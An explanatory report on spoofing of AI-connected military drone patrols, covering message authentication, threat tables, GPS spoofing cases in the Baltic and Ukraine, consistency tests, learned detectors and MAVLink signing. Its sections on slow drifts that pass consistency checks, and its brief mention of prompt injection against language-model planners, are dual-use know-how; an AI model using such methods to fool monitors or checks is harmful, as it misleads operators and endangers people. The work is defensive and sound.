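# Spoofing of AI-Connected Military Systems: Detection, Defence and Operator Training

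## How messages reach a military AI system and where they can be altered

Spoofing is sending a false signal or message that the receiver takes for a genuine one. Jamming is drowning out a signal so that nobody can receive it. Both are old practices in war, but they matter more now because drones, sensors and decision software act on messages from other machines, often before any person has read them. A crew usually knows when jamming has cut off a signal, but its instruments may look normal when it receives a spoofed one.

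Much of the public data comes from civilian traffic, which suffers from the same interference. In *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Gaur reports an estimate by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that GPS spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 per cent between January and August 2024 and affected hundreds of flights. The highest concentration of maritime jamming on record occurred in early 2026, during the crisis in the Middle East. Federico Mantellassi, a UNIDIR researcher whom Gaur quotes, calls interference one of the key justifications for putting AI into weapons, since a drone that has lost its radio link can still navigate and pick out targets with onboard software. But the drone then relies more on its camera, motion sensors and trained model, and an adversary can feed false data to those too.

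### One message, from a bridge to an order

In a fictional patrol, one operator at a ground station supervises four unarmed reconnaissance drones, numbered 1 to 4, which are scouting a road that a supply convoy will take that evening. Fusion software at the station combines what the drones send into one map. A planning assistant built on a language model reads the map and incoming text reports and proposes where the drones should look next.

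Drone 2 flies over a bridge with a truck parked on it. Light from the truck reaches the drone's camera, and radio signals from navigation satellites reach the receiver that works out the drone's position and time. An adversary can already interfere at this point, without breaking into a computer, by placing a decoy truck or sending false satellite signals.

The sensors turn these signals into numbers, an image model on board labels the object a truck, and the drone attaches a position and a time. This data crosses a small network inside the drone before it reaches the radio. Hayden, Woolrich and Sobolewski (2018), in *Providing Cyber Situational Awareness on Defense Platform Networks*, examined the internal networks of military platforms and concluded that these networks provide no security features such as authentication or encryption. Their account is eight years old and relies heavily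 on US Army avionics, so a newer drone may be better protected. A defender has to ask the manufacturer, though, because the internal network may be unprotected even when the radio link is secure.

The data link then carries the report to the ground station, perhaps using another drone as a relay. Anyone in range can record the transmission or try to imitate it, and an attacker who controls the relay can change it.

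At the station the report enters sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture. Drone 3 passed the same bridge ten minutes ago and reported nothing there, so either a truck has arrived since or one of the drones is wrong. Jacob Simpson's *Operations in deception* (2020), an article in the Australian defence publication The Forge, describes the same process on a larger scale. Separate models process images, text and signals, and a fusion model combines their outputs. The combined picture is used to predict what the enemy will do, and a final model recommends a response to the commander. Simpson, who writes from the attacker's side, concludes that an inaccuracy in one phase carries into every later one. This is always true only where there is a single source or all the sources share the flaw. Otherwise, fusion can dilute an error if other sources contradict it and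 the software gives them enough weight.

The planning assistant reads the fused map and proposes that Drone 3 go back for a second look. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a higher-stakes example. The software fuses intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, and then recalculates the strike options when a target prepares to move. They argue that such systems shape the decision before a human becomes involved. A spoofed input introduced several steps earlier would reach the officer as one entry in such a list, with a confidence level beside it.

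The patrol's operator sees an icon and a proposed route on the map, and approves the route. The station sends the order back over the same radio link, and Drone 3 turns. The order is also a message, and the autopilot can check whether it makes sense only against any limits its designers set.

### A false sender, changed content, an untrue report

Suppose that the map shows the bridge as clear while the truck is still standing on it. Several quite different things may have happened.

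An adversary's transmitter may have sent "bridge clear" under Drone 2's name. This would be a false-origin message, which claims to come from someone other than its real sender. The defence is authentication, which proves that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. The adversary does not have Drone 2's key, so the ground station can reject the message.

It is also possible that Drone 2 reported the truck correctly and someone changed the report on its way. The defence against this is integrity, which means that nobody changed the message after it was sent. The sender computes a short check value from the message and a key, and any later change to the message breaks the match. The same calculation often provides both authentication and integrity, so people tend to treat them as the same thing. The difference matters when messages pass through relays. If each radio hop makes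 its own fresh check, the station can confirm that the last relay was genuine, but not whether an earlier relay changed the contents.

Drone 2 itself may also have sent "bridge clear" with the right key and every character intact. The message could still be wrong because false satellite signals had shifted the drone's position and its camera was pointing at a different bridge upstream. It would pass every cryptographic check, and a longer key would make no difference. An independent check would help, meaning a comparison with a source that the same attack would not also have altered. The same remedy applies to decoys, faulty sensors and compromised members, which are genuine devices or agents in the team that an adversary controls or misleads.

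In a replay attack, the adversary records Drone 2's genuine "bridge clear" message in the morning and sends it again in the evening. Replay fits none of these descriptions neatly, because the key is right, the content is unchanged, and the message was true when first sent. To stop it, the sender has to include a time or a running number in the data protected by the check value, so that the station can recognise an old message.

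Hayden and colleagues, approaching the problem from engineering, divide attacks in much the same way. The attacks they describe include a compromised device on a platform's network impersonating another device, modifying data in transit between others, or deliberately sending incorrect data in its normal messages. A monitor can often spot the cruder attacks from a wrong address, an unexpected message type or a message that arrives off schedule. A falsified sensor value shows none of these signs, so the monitor has to extract the value, follow it over time and compare it with a model of normal behaviour. A whole platform can require this for dozens of devices and hundreds of different messages. Hayden and colleagues propose a "Cyber Warning Receiver" that would do this with machine learning, but they give no figures for how often it would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

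Authentication is necessary even with good independent checks, because those checks cannot verify orders. Somebody can compare a report with the world to see whether it is true, but an order such as "Fly to this point" describes nothing that a second camera could confirm. For orders, the drone depends on proof of the sender and on fixed limits, such as an area it may not leave.

Three rates matter when judging how well such checks work. The hit rate is the share of altered messages that a detector or person flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine messages that the detector or person flags. The base rate is the share of all messages that are altered. When the base rate is very low, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

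### The table of trusted messages

The first task in defending the patrol is to list every message the system acts on. Each message gets a row in a table, with columns for where it comes from, what proves the sender, which independent check exists, what harm follows if the message is false, and how much time there is to notice. That time runs from the false message's arrival to the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm. It helps to record how long the check takes as well, since a check that finishes later than that can't prevent the harm.

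The six rows below are for the patrol, and all the times are illustrative. Inertial navigation, in the first row, means estimating position from measured acceleration and rotation, without outside signals.

| Message | Source | Proof of sender | Independent check and its duration | Harm if false | Time left to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone's position and time | Satellite navigation signals | None | Inertial navigation, 60 seconds | Severe: the drone crosses a border and its sightings land in the wrong place | 90 seconds |
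| "Bridge clear" | A drone's camera and image model | The drone's own key | A second drone views the bridge, 3 minutes | Severe: the convoy drives into danger | 10 minutes |
| "Road flooded, use the north track" | Text from a neighbouring unit, which headquarters forwards | Headquarters' login; nothing for the original author | Voice call to the unit, 4 minutes | Severe: the convoy takes a track that the enemy chose | 5 minutes |
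| Proposed search plan | Planning assistant | It runs on the station; nothing shows which inputs shaped the plan | Operator opens the underlying reports, 2 minutes | Severe: all four drones leave the road unwatched | 1 minute |
| Order to fly to a point | Ground station | A separate key for each drone | Autopilot compares the point with the permitted area, 1 second | Moderate: loss of one drone | 5 seconds |
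| Battery level | The drone's own sensor | The drone's own key | Comparison with time since take-off, 10 seconds | Moderate: loss of one drone | 15 minutes |

The rows are ranked by harm, from most to least, and within each level of harm by margin, smallest first. The margin is the time left to notice minus the time the check takes. The search plan ranks first, with a margin of minus one minute, because the operator has to approve it a minute before the check can finish. The drone's position follows with a margin of 30 seconds, then the flooded road with one minute and the bridge with seven. The order (4 seconds) and the battery level (nearly 15 minutes) come last because a mistake in either would lose only one drone.

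The plan ranks worst, even though it is never sent by radio, because it inherits every error in the reports beneath it and the operator has the least opportunity to look at them. A simple fix would be to display the underlying reports next to the plan. If that cut the check to 30 seconds, the margin would rise to plus 30 seconds, the same as for the drone's position.

The flight order ranks low only because of the keys. Without them, an adversary could steer all four drones, the harm would become severe, and a margin of four seconds would move the row up to second place. Re-ranking the table with one protection removed is a quick way to find out which protections matter most.

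Many risk registers multiply a score for harm by a score for likelihood. This works poorly for spoofing because nobody knows how likely a particular deception is, and an adversary who learns which attacks the defenders thought improbable has a reason to choose one of them.

A check listed in the check column may be vulnerable to the same attack as the message it is meant to verify. For example, a second drone can independently confirm whether a truck is on a bridge, but not which bridge it is if both drones get their position from the same satellite signals. A careful team writes down what each check depends on and removes any that the same attack would compromise.

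### Starting from components or from harm

Listing six rows is easy, but a real system has far more, and it is hard not to miss the important ones. Two sets of methods can help, and they start from opposite ends.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems. Its entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system to test it. An analyst using ATLAS goes through a system component by component, looks up the known techniques against each, and checks what defences exist against them. The US Department of Defense bases much of its advice on this catalogue. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lists 23 threats to AI systems in use, including evasion of the model,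 injection attacks, broken authentication and floods of junk data.

Such a list is useful because attackers or testers have actually done the things on it, but it is less useful for the patrol. It gives one short paragraph of high-level mitigations, from cryptography to monitoring, for all 23 threats, although cryptography protects against a forged sender and not against a decoy truck. The list centres on the model and the computers around it, so it omits false satellite navigation signals and replayed radio messages. DoD presents the tables as a reasonable starting point and says they are not a complete analysis.

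In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) begin their analysis with the loss. Their method, STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), extends a hazard analysis technique from safety engineering. It focuses on the structure that allowed the system to enter a vulnerable state rather than on the attacker. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) divides the underlying technique into four steps, which would apply to the patrol as follows.

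1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that the convoy drives into a danger that the drones were there to find. The hazard is a map that shows a stretch of road as clear although nobody has looked at it recently.
2. Model the control structure, that is, who commands what and what information comes back. The operator commands the drones and releases the convoy, and sees the road only through the map.
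3. Identify the unsafe control actions. The operator releases the convoy while the bridge is unobserved.
4. Identify the scenarios that could lead there.

Spoofing is one such scenario. In another, drone 2's link drops out, the fusion software keeps the last "clear" on the map, and the display does not show how old the report is. The operator releases the convoy, even though the software has worked as specified and nobody has sent a false message. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* stresses this kind of cause, in which components interact unsafely even if none of them has failed. An adversary who understood the display could also produce a false "clear" by jamming alone. A search through a catalogue of attacks on AI models could easily miss this attack.

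STPA-Sec can miss attacks because its fourth step depends on what the team knows about adversaries. People who have never heard of adversarial inputs (objects, images or signals designed to make a machine-learning model give wrong outputs) will not write a scenario that contains one. The method also takes time to learn. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a pilot where one or two people analyse a single threat, after training that takes a few weeks for someone already working in system safety.

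It is harder to say how much better the method protects a system. *A STPA-Sec Case Study* (2020) applies it to a notional small unmanned aircraft to identify early security requirements. That is encouraging for anyone with a system like the patrol's, but a study of a notional aircraft cannot show whether the requirements would have stopped an attack. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) contends that older tools such as fault trees rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete. She may well be right, though she is also the leading advocate of the alternative.

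It is sensible for a small team to identify possible losses before consulting the ATLAS catalogue. The losses determine which rows the table needs and how high they rank. The team can then use ATLAS to find ways each row could go wrong that it would not have thought of.

### US guidance in 2025 and 2026

The tailoring guide dates from 14 July 2025 and remains in use. The department, which the Trump administration has since rebranded as the Department of War, still listed it in its chief information officer's (DoW CIO) online library in July 2026. A software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 also relies on the guide. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that develop proprietary software may use only AI services that follow the guide's cybersecurity requirements and have formal approval.

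The part of the guide most useful for the table of trusted messages concerns the authorization boundary, the line around everything an official approves to operate as one system. DoD tells organisations to assess the outside connections and data streams on which an AI system depends, and requires a security agreement for each interaction with a system beyond the boundary. A US unit can use those agreements as a list of senders, but the list will be incomplete because there is no other party to sign an agreement for light falling on a camera or radio signals from a satellite. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though DoD wants organisations to use it when they upgrade those systems and when they carry out the annual review of their security controls. Weapons systems, including autonomous vehicles, go through the department's ordinary authorization process,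 with a separate requirements guide for control systems.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act, became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and to report to Congress on existing practices and gaps by 31 August. The policy must set training requirements so that staff can identify and mitigate weaknesses specific to AI. It must also cover seven named threats, including model tampering and prompt injection, which means placing text in data so that a language model treats it as an instruction.

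A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires a security framework for the AI technology the department buys. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Binders won't stop bullets* (July 2026) noted that the mid-June deadline for the first status report on that framework had passed.

The seven threats in section 1512 mostly involve stealing the model, corrupting it or manipulating it through prompts. They do not include a forged sender on a radio link or a genuine drone that reports the wrong bridge. The wording leaves room to add such cases, but for now defenders need their own table to cover navigation signals, sensor reports and partner units.

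## False satellite navigation signals and how to check position

The drone's position and time message is the only one in the patrol's table with no proof of who sent it, and every sighting depends on that message.

### How a receiver works out where it is

Satellite navigation uses signals from systems such as the American GPS and the European Galileo to find a receiver's position and the time. Each satellite, about 20,000 km up, broadcasts its position and the exact time it sent the signal. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Light travels 300 m in a microsecond, so an error of 0.13 microseconds in the delay changes the calculated distance by about 40 m.

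The satellites carry atomic clocks and the receiver has a cheap one. Its error adds the same amount to every distance it measures:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

A receiver needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error. Three satellites, the number often given in popular explanations, are enough only if the receiver already knows its height or the exact time. Because the receiver also calculates the time, a spoofer can falsify a drone's clock as well as its calculated position. This weakens any replay protection that relies on timestamps.

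Governments publish the format of the open civil signals so anyone can build a receiver, and a spoofer can use the same documents. The real signals are very faint when they arrive. Alexander Litreev, a cybersecurity expert quoted in The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep*, explains that an imitation only has to be slightly "louder" than the original. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 km away, a thousand times closer than the satellite, needs about a millionth of the power to arrive equally strong.

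The receiver calculates its position from the signal delays it has measured. Many receivers use a fifth or sixth satellite to check that all the distances agree. This works well against one faulty satellite, but it can't detect a spoofer who imitates the whole set consistently, because the distances still agree.

### From a false position to a wrong turn

The receiver's output goes to a navigation filter, software that combines readings from several sensors into one running estimate of position, speed and heading. The filter starts from its last estimate and uses the measured acceleration and rotation to predict where the drone should be a moment later. It then moves this prediction part of the way towards the satellite position, by an amount that depends on how large an error the designers expect from each source.

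The autopilot steers to keep this estimate on the planned route. If false signals shift drone 2's reported position 60 m to the east, the autopilot flies west until the reported position is back on the route. The drone is then 60 m west of the route, but the operator's map shows it on the route.

Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) catalogued the spoofing patterns now seen around the world, the most common of which are circular tracks of various sizes and speeds. They simulated the effect of these patterns on drones that depended on satellite navigation to different degrees, and found that some patterns made drones crash rather than just drift. An independent source of heading helped to prevent crashes, probably because a drone without one has to infer which way it is pointing from the false track.

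Civilian researchers demonstrated both effects more than a decade ago. According to the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas (RNL, 2026), Todd Humphreys built the first publicly recognised GPS spoofer in 2008, a year after experts considered the task too difficult for a layman. His group made an $80,000 drone plummet towards the ground in 2012 and steered a superyacht, the White Rose of Drachs, a mile off course in 2013. The yacht case is more instructive for the patrol because the shift was subtle.

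The best-known military case is much less certain. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011 and claimed to have landed it by spoofing its GPS. US officials blamed a malfunction. Academic papers have since repeated Iran's account as fact, but it is still only a claim, and Iran had the most to gain from making it.

### Stray drones in the Baltic

The war in Ukraine provides far more evidence. In the spring of 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones bound for Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea repeatedly came down in allied countries. One hit a power plant chimney in Estonia and another struck empty fuel tanks in Latvia, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). On 19 May, a Romanian fighter jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The next day, members of Lithuania's parliament took shelter as a drone approached.

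Lithuania blames the interference on transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of the country's communications regulator, said in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas there from three in early 2025 to 36, with a reach of 450 km. *Europe must strengthen the resilience of its satellite navigation system*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Transport and Communications, reports at least five sources of interference in March 2025 and 31 by October. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on the same regulator's data. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) provides some outside support, reporting that researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced Baltic interference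 to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, each beside a known Russian electronic warfare unit.

LB.ua's *У Литві заявили що Росія може підміняти GPS-сигнали до 450 км* (2026) reports that the regulator estimated the 450 km range from disruptions to ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their own positions. Signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them from reaching distant receivers at low altitude. For illustration, an antenna on a 30 m mast can reach an airliner at 11 km altitude from about 450 km away, but a drone at 100 m from only about 65 km. If the stray drones were flying low, transmitters much closer to their route probably caused most of the interference. Litreev mentions Pskov and St Petersburg as well as Kaliningrad.

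Ukraine and the Baltic governments agree that Russian interference threw the drones off course. They agree less on whether Russia chose where the drones would go. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said that Russia was redirecting them "deliberately". In NDTV's *Ukrainian Drones Stray Into Baltic Airspace, Raising Tensions With Russia*, a foreign policy adviser to Lithuania's president called this possible. Ukraine's foreign minister said that his country's investigations had proved it, but Ukraine would bear more of the blame if Russia had not steered the drones, so its word alone cannot settle the matter. A senior Swedish military source gave NDTV a different explanation, that Ukraine flies its drones close to the border on purpose because it knows Russia won't want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. Russia denies steering the drones and accuses the Baltic states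 of helping the attacks.

Guiding a particular drone to a chosen place is much harder than making it lose its way, because the spoofer has to know roughly where the drone is and keep adjusting the false signal as it moves. A blanket false signal doesn't require this, but it can also leave a drone in the wrong country. In September 2026 NATO jets shot down a Russian Gerbera drone over Lithuania. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) quotes the Lithuanian president relaying preliminary information that the drone was on its way to attack Ukraine when Ukrainian electronic warfare diverted it. Nobody has suggested that Ukraine meant to send an armed drone to Lithuania. A drone's arrival in an allied country is therefore weak evidence that the spoofer intended to send it there.

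Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on a single night in November. At about the same time, Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* gave rival explanations that had hardly changed since May.

### Lima and the Gulf

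Ukraine also spoofs on a large scale. Its Lima system, made by the Ukrainian company Cascade Systems, jams and spoofs satellite navigation to divert Russian drones and missiles. The system is named after its most visible side effect. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report in which the navigation system of a car near Kyiv placed it in Lima, Peru, 7,628 miles away. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to satellite navigation, writes that Lima is apparently countering many of Russia's best weapons. It also warns that governments at war spread misinformation and that reporters sometimes misunderstand this subject. The developers' success figures remain unconfirmed.

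A position on the other side of the world is easy to recognise as false, but the drone still doesn't know where it really is. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says in New Scientist's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones* that much spoofing simply puts wrong timing information into a fake signal, which confuses the drone. Against a well-defended drone, such crude spoofing has the same effect as jamming. The drone has to switch to a fallback mode, a reduced way of operating that does not rely on satellite navigation.

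Gaur reports record maritime interference around the Gulf in early 2026. This was jamming, but outside observers often find it hard to tell jamming from spoofing. Ships broadcast the position that their receivers compute, and tracking services plot these broadcasts. A jammed ship may vanish from the chart or stay frozen in one place, whereas a spoofed one appears somewhere it is not, perhaps going round in circles. Counts of affected ships are therefore a better guide to how widespread interference is than to whether it was jamming or spoofing. A spoofed ship also spreads the error, because any map that uses its broadcast contains a genuine message with a false position.

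### What each defence leaves open

A directional antenna can weaken false signals before the receiver processes them. Genuine signals arrive from many parts of the sky, while a ground-based spoofer usually sends all its imitations from one direction near the horizon. An antenna with several elements can reduce its reception from that direction. Defense News reports that Ukraine's newer long-range drones carry such antennas, together with cameras and inertial backups. An antenna can suppress only a limited number of directions at once, so an adversary with several transmitters may overwhelm it. The extra weight and cost also matter more on a small reconnaissance drone than on a long-range one.

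Encrypted military signals use a code that only the holder of a secret key can generate. An adversary without the key can't create a false signal, but can still jam the real one or replay it with a delay. Commanders may also hesitate to put valuable keys into cheap drones that the enemy is likely to recover. If a receiver switches to the open civil signal whenever it loses the encrypted one, an adversary can jam the encrypted signal and then spoof the civil one.

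Galileo offers some protection on its open signal by signing the navigation message, the data that describes the satellites' orbits and clocks. The satellite first sends a check value, then releases the key for it a little later, too late for a forger to use it. The receiver needs the approximate time from another source, or it might accept a message forged after the key's release. The larger weakness is that the signature does not cover when the message arrives. Receivers calculate position from arrival times, so an adversary who relays genuine signed messages with altered delays can shift the calculated position while every signature remains valid.

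Radio signals cannot spoof inertial navigation, but small errors in measured acceleration build up into large errors in position. Inertial navigation also has to start from a known point, and if a drone's starting position is false, its later position estimates will include that error.

Matching camera images to a stored map gives a position whose error does not grow with time. It works badly over water, snow or repetitive fields, and an ordinary camera may capture too little detail at night or in fog. Old maps cause mistakes where fighting has changed the ground. The software also needs to search a wide enough area. If it searches only near the position given by satellite navigation, and that position is false, it may match the images to a similar crossroads in the wrong place.

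Ground-based radio navigation is another possibility. RNTF says that the Russian system, Chayka, is still available in Ukraine, and cites a Stanford professor who calls such signals exceptionally hard to jam or spoof. But RNTF exists to promote this technology, and it interprets the Lima report as showing that some advanced Russian weapons do not use it.

The patrol can also compare readings across its four drones. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends research into detection by a swarm, in which several drones compare observations. Agreement between the drones does not rule out spoofing, because one transmitter may have captured them all. A single transmitter gives every receiver the same relative delays, so every captured receiver computes the same position. If the four drones report one location while their radio links show them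 to be hundreds of metres apart, that is good evidence of spoofing.

### The consistency test

Most of these defences supply a second estimate of position. The drone still needs a rule for deciding when two estimates differ too much. The usual rule divides the difference by the error one would expect in it:

ratio = (reported position − predicted position) ÷ expected error of the difference

Suppose that drone 2's satellite position has a typical error of 3 m and its one-second prediction a typical error of 4 m. All numbers in this example are illustrative. If the two errors are independent, they sometimes add up and sometimes partly cancel, so we combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root. The difference between the two positions then has a typical error of √(3² + 4²) = 5 m.

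The designers also have to choose the ratio above which the system raises an alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve and the system checks once a second, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about every six minutes (once in 370 checks), and a limit of 4 gives one about every four and a half hours (once in 16,000 checks). The patrol uses 4. Extreme errors are more common in practice than under a bell curve, for instance when signals bounce off buildings, so the designers should test the limit against recorded flights.

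Suppose an adversary now shifts the reported position by 40 m within one second. The ratio is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, which is twice the limit, so the drone rejects the position.

A more patient adversary shifts the false position by 1 m every second. The first difference is 1 m and the ratio is 0.2, so the filter accepts the position and moves its estimate most of the way towards it. The next prediction starts from that slightly false estimate, so the difference stays below 2 m and the ratio below 0.4, however long the attack lasts. After a minute, the drone is about 60 m off course and the filter has accepted all sixty false positions.

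To catch this, the drone has to keep a separate inertial track that the satellite positions have not corrected. It takes the position from a minute ago, adds the movement its inertial sensors have measured since then, and compares the result with the position reported now. If the inertial error after one minute is 12 m and the uncertainty in the two positions is again 5 m, the expected error is √(12² + 5²) = 13 m. The false shift of 60 m is 4.6 times the expected error, so the drone raises an alarm. This is why the patrol's table gives the inertial check 60 seconds.

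Comparing satellite and inertial positions for longer can make a false shift harder to detect, because a constant error in measured acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time. An inertial error of 12 m after one minute becomes 300 m after five. A false signal that drifts by 0.2 m per second shifts the position by 12 m after one minute and 60 m after five, so the inertial check fails at one minute and performs even worse at five.

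| Attack | Compared with | False shift | Expected error | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of 40 m | Prediction over 1 second | 40 m | 5 m | 8 | Alarm |
| Drift of 1 m per second | Prediction over 1 second | Difference below 2 m | 5 m | Below 0.4 | Passes |
| Drift of 1 m per second | Inertial track over 1 minute | 60 m | 13 m | 4.6 | Alarm |
| Drift of 0.2 m per second | Inertial track over 1 minute | 12 m | 13 m | 0.9 | Passes |
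| Drift of 0.2 m per second | Inertial track over 5 minutes | 60 m | 300 m | 0.2 | Passes |
| Drift of 0.2 m per second | Camera and map, after 4 minutes | 48 m | 10.4 m | 4.6 | Alarm |

With these numbers, the inertial comparison works best over about 39 seconds, when the inertial error has grown to equal the 5 m uncertainty in the positions. Even then, it misses any drift slower than about 0.7 m per second. A better inertial sensor would lower that limit, but not to zero.

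The camera does better in the last row because its error, here 10 m, does not grow between one minute and four. The ratio reaches 4 once the false shift passes about 42 m, however slowly the adversary introduces it. A defender can then judge whether the mission can tolerate an error of that size. It may not matter on an open road, but could be too much near a border or where two bridges stand side by side.

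The test can also fail without any sign in the numbers. Many filters continually estimate the faults of their inertial sensors. During a slow attack, such a filter may mistake the drift for a sensor fault and "correct" the healthy sensor to match the false signal, so the separate track must not use the filter's corrections. If the adversary stops shifting the position after two minutes, a comparison that covers only the last minute will show nothing wrong, although the drone is still off course. An alarm should therefore stay on until an independent source has confirmed the position.

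### Detectors that learn from flight records

A slow attack keeps pushing the position in the same direction, whereas genuine errors scatter. A model trained on sequences can learn to recognise this pattern without anyone choosing how long a period to compare. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this on road vehicles, using a detector that tracks how the mismatch between satellite position and motion changes over time. On one dataset it caught 95.7 per cent of the spoofed samples and wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of the genuine ones. On another, the figures were 97.3 and 3.2 per cent. A rival model caught more on the second dataset, 98.3 per cent, but wrongly flagged 6.8 per cent of the genuine samples. These results may not carry over to the patrol, because drones are not confined to roads as cars are.

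General forecasting models might need no training on the vehicle's data. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using Google's TimesFM as a second detector behind a conventional one, in the hope of catching attacks designed to evade the first. TimesFM predicts the next values of a series and their uncertainty, but it forecasts each measurement separately, so it does not model how speed and position should fit together. The consistency test uses that relationship. A forecast from recent history could also follow a slow drift, since the history already contains it.

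The most relevant test for drones comes from East Texas A&M University. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026), the university's own account, describes a study by Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye and colleagues that a peer-reviewed workshop has accepted. The researchers used a public dataset of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time.

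The detector looks for signs that the drone's reported location is wrong, using its speed, direction and time in motion instead of GPS data, much as a navigator without satellites would. The team compared eight models. Some were trained only on flight records, while others had been pretrained on large collections of data recorded over time. For the pretrained models, the team trained a separate component to sort short stretches of flight into normal and abnormal. These models did best, which surprised the researchers. Given only ten consecutive readings, a model called Chronos scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that balances the share of abnormal stretches caught against the share of alerts that are correct.

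The team tested the models on 22 whole flights kept out of training. This was sound because stretches from the same flight resemble each other, so a model trained on one could do well on another by recognising the flight rather than the attack. The test set is still small, though, because its many short stretches come from only 22 independent combinations of route, weather and attack.

The 97.5 per cent score does not show the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately. If half the test stretches were abnormal, the score could mean a hit rate of 97.5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent, but other combinations would give the same score. On a real patrol, where abnormal stretches are much rarer, a much smaller share of the alerts would be correct. An earlier thesis from the same group, *Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks* (Shin, 2025), reports false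 positives separately, at below 1 per cent, with classification performance of up to 98.9 per cent.

A detector that uses only motion data presumably depends on the false position changing how the drone flies. A sudden false location makes the autopilot turn hard, which shows up in the data. A drift of 0.2 m per second leads to corrections that a light crosswind would also cause. The published score does not separate fast attacks from slow ones, and the patrol most needs help with slow ones. The study also analysed only recorded flights, and the researchers describe in-flight checks as a next step. For now, it makes sense to use such a model alongside the consistency test and the camera, and to try it first on slow drifts recorded with the patrol's own drones.

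## Proving who sent a message and that it was not changed

A drone receives its orders by radio as a string of bits, and an adversary's radio can send the same string. The patrol's flight orders rank low in the table of trusted messages only because the ground station shares a separate secret key with each drone.

### How a drone checks an order

The sender computes a short check value, called a message authentication code, from the message and the key. The computation uses a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing one character of the input changes the number unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the number. The key is part of the input, so someone without the key cannot compute the code for a new message.

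MAVLink, the message format of the two main open-source drone autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, is a convenient example because its rules are public. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the code, which it calls a signature, as follows:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + message + link number + timestamp)

The sender uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, to calculate a 48-bit value from the message and a secret key, and sends that value with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. There are about 281 trillion possible 48-bit values, so an adversary who tried a thousand random guesses a second would need about 8,900 years on average to hit the right one.

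Suppose drone 3 holds two keys. It shares key 30 with the ground station and accepts it for orders. It shares key 31 with drone 1 and accepts it only for sightings. Every order also carries a running number. All keys, numbers and codes here are illustrative. Drone 3 makes three checks.

1. Does the key belong to the named sender, and may that sender give orders?
2. Does the code match the message?
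3. Is the number higher than that of the last order accepted?

| What arrives | Key | Number | Code received | Code drone 3 computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fly to point 12", from the station | 30 | 208 | 9b4e | 9b4e | Accepted |
| Order 209, which a relay has changed from "point 14" to "point 41" | 30 | 209 | 2c7a | e816 | Fails check 2: the codes differ |
| A recording of order 208, an hour later | 30 | 208 | 9b4e | 9b4e | Fails check 3: the last order was 231 |
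| "Fly to point 41" in the station's name, from an adversary who has captured drone 1 | 31 | 232 | 70d3 | Not needed | Fails check 1: key 31 belongs to drone 1 |

An adversary who evades one check fails another. If they raise the number on the recording to 232, the code no longer matches, because it also covers the number. If they name key 30 in the false order, they have to guess the code.

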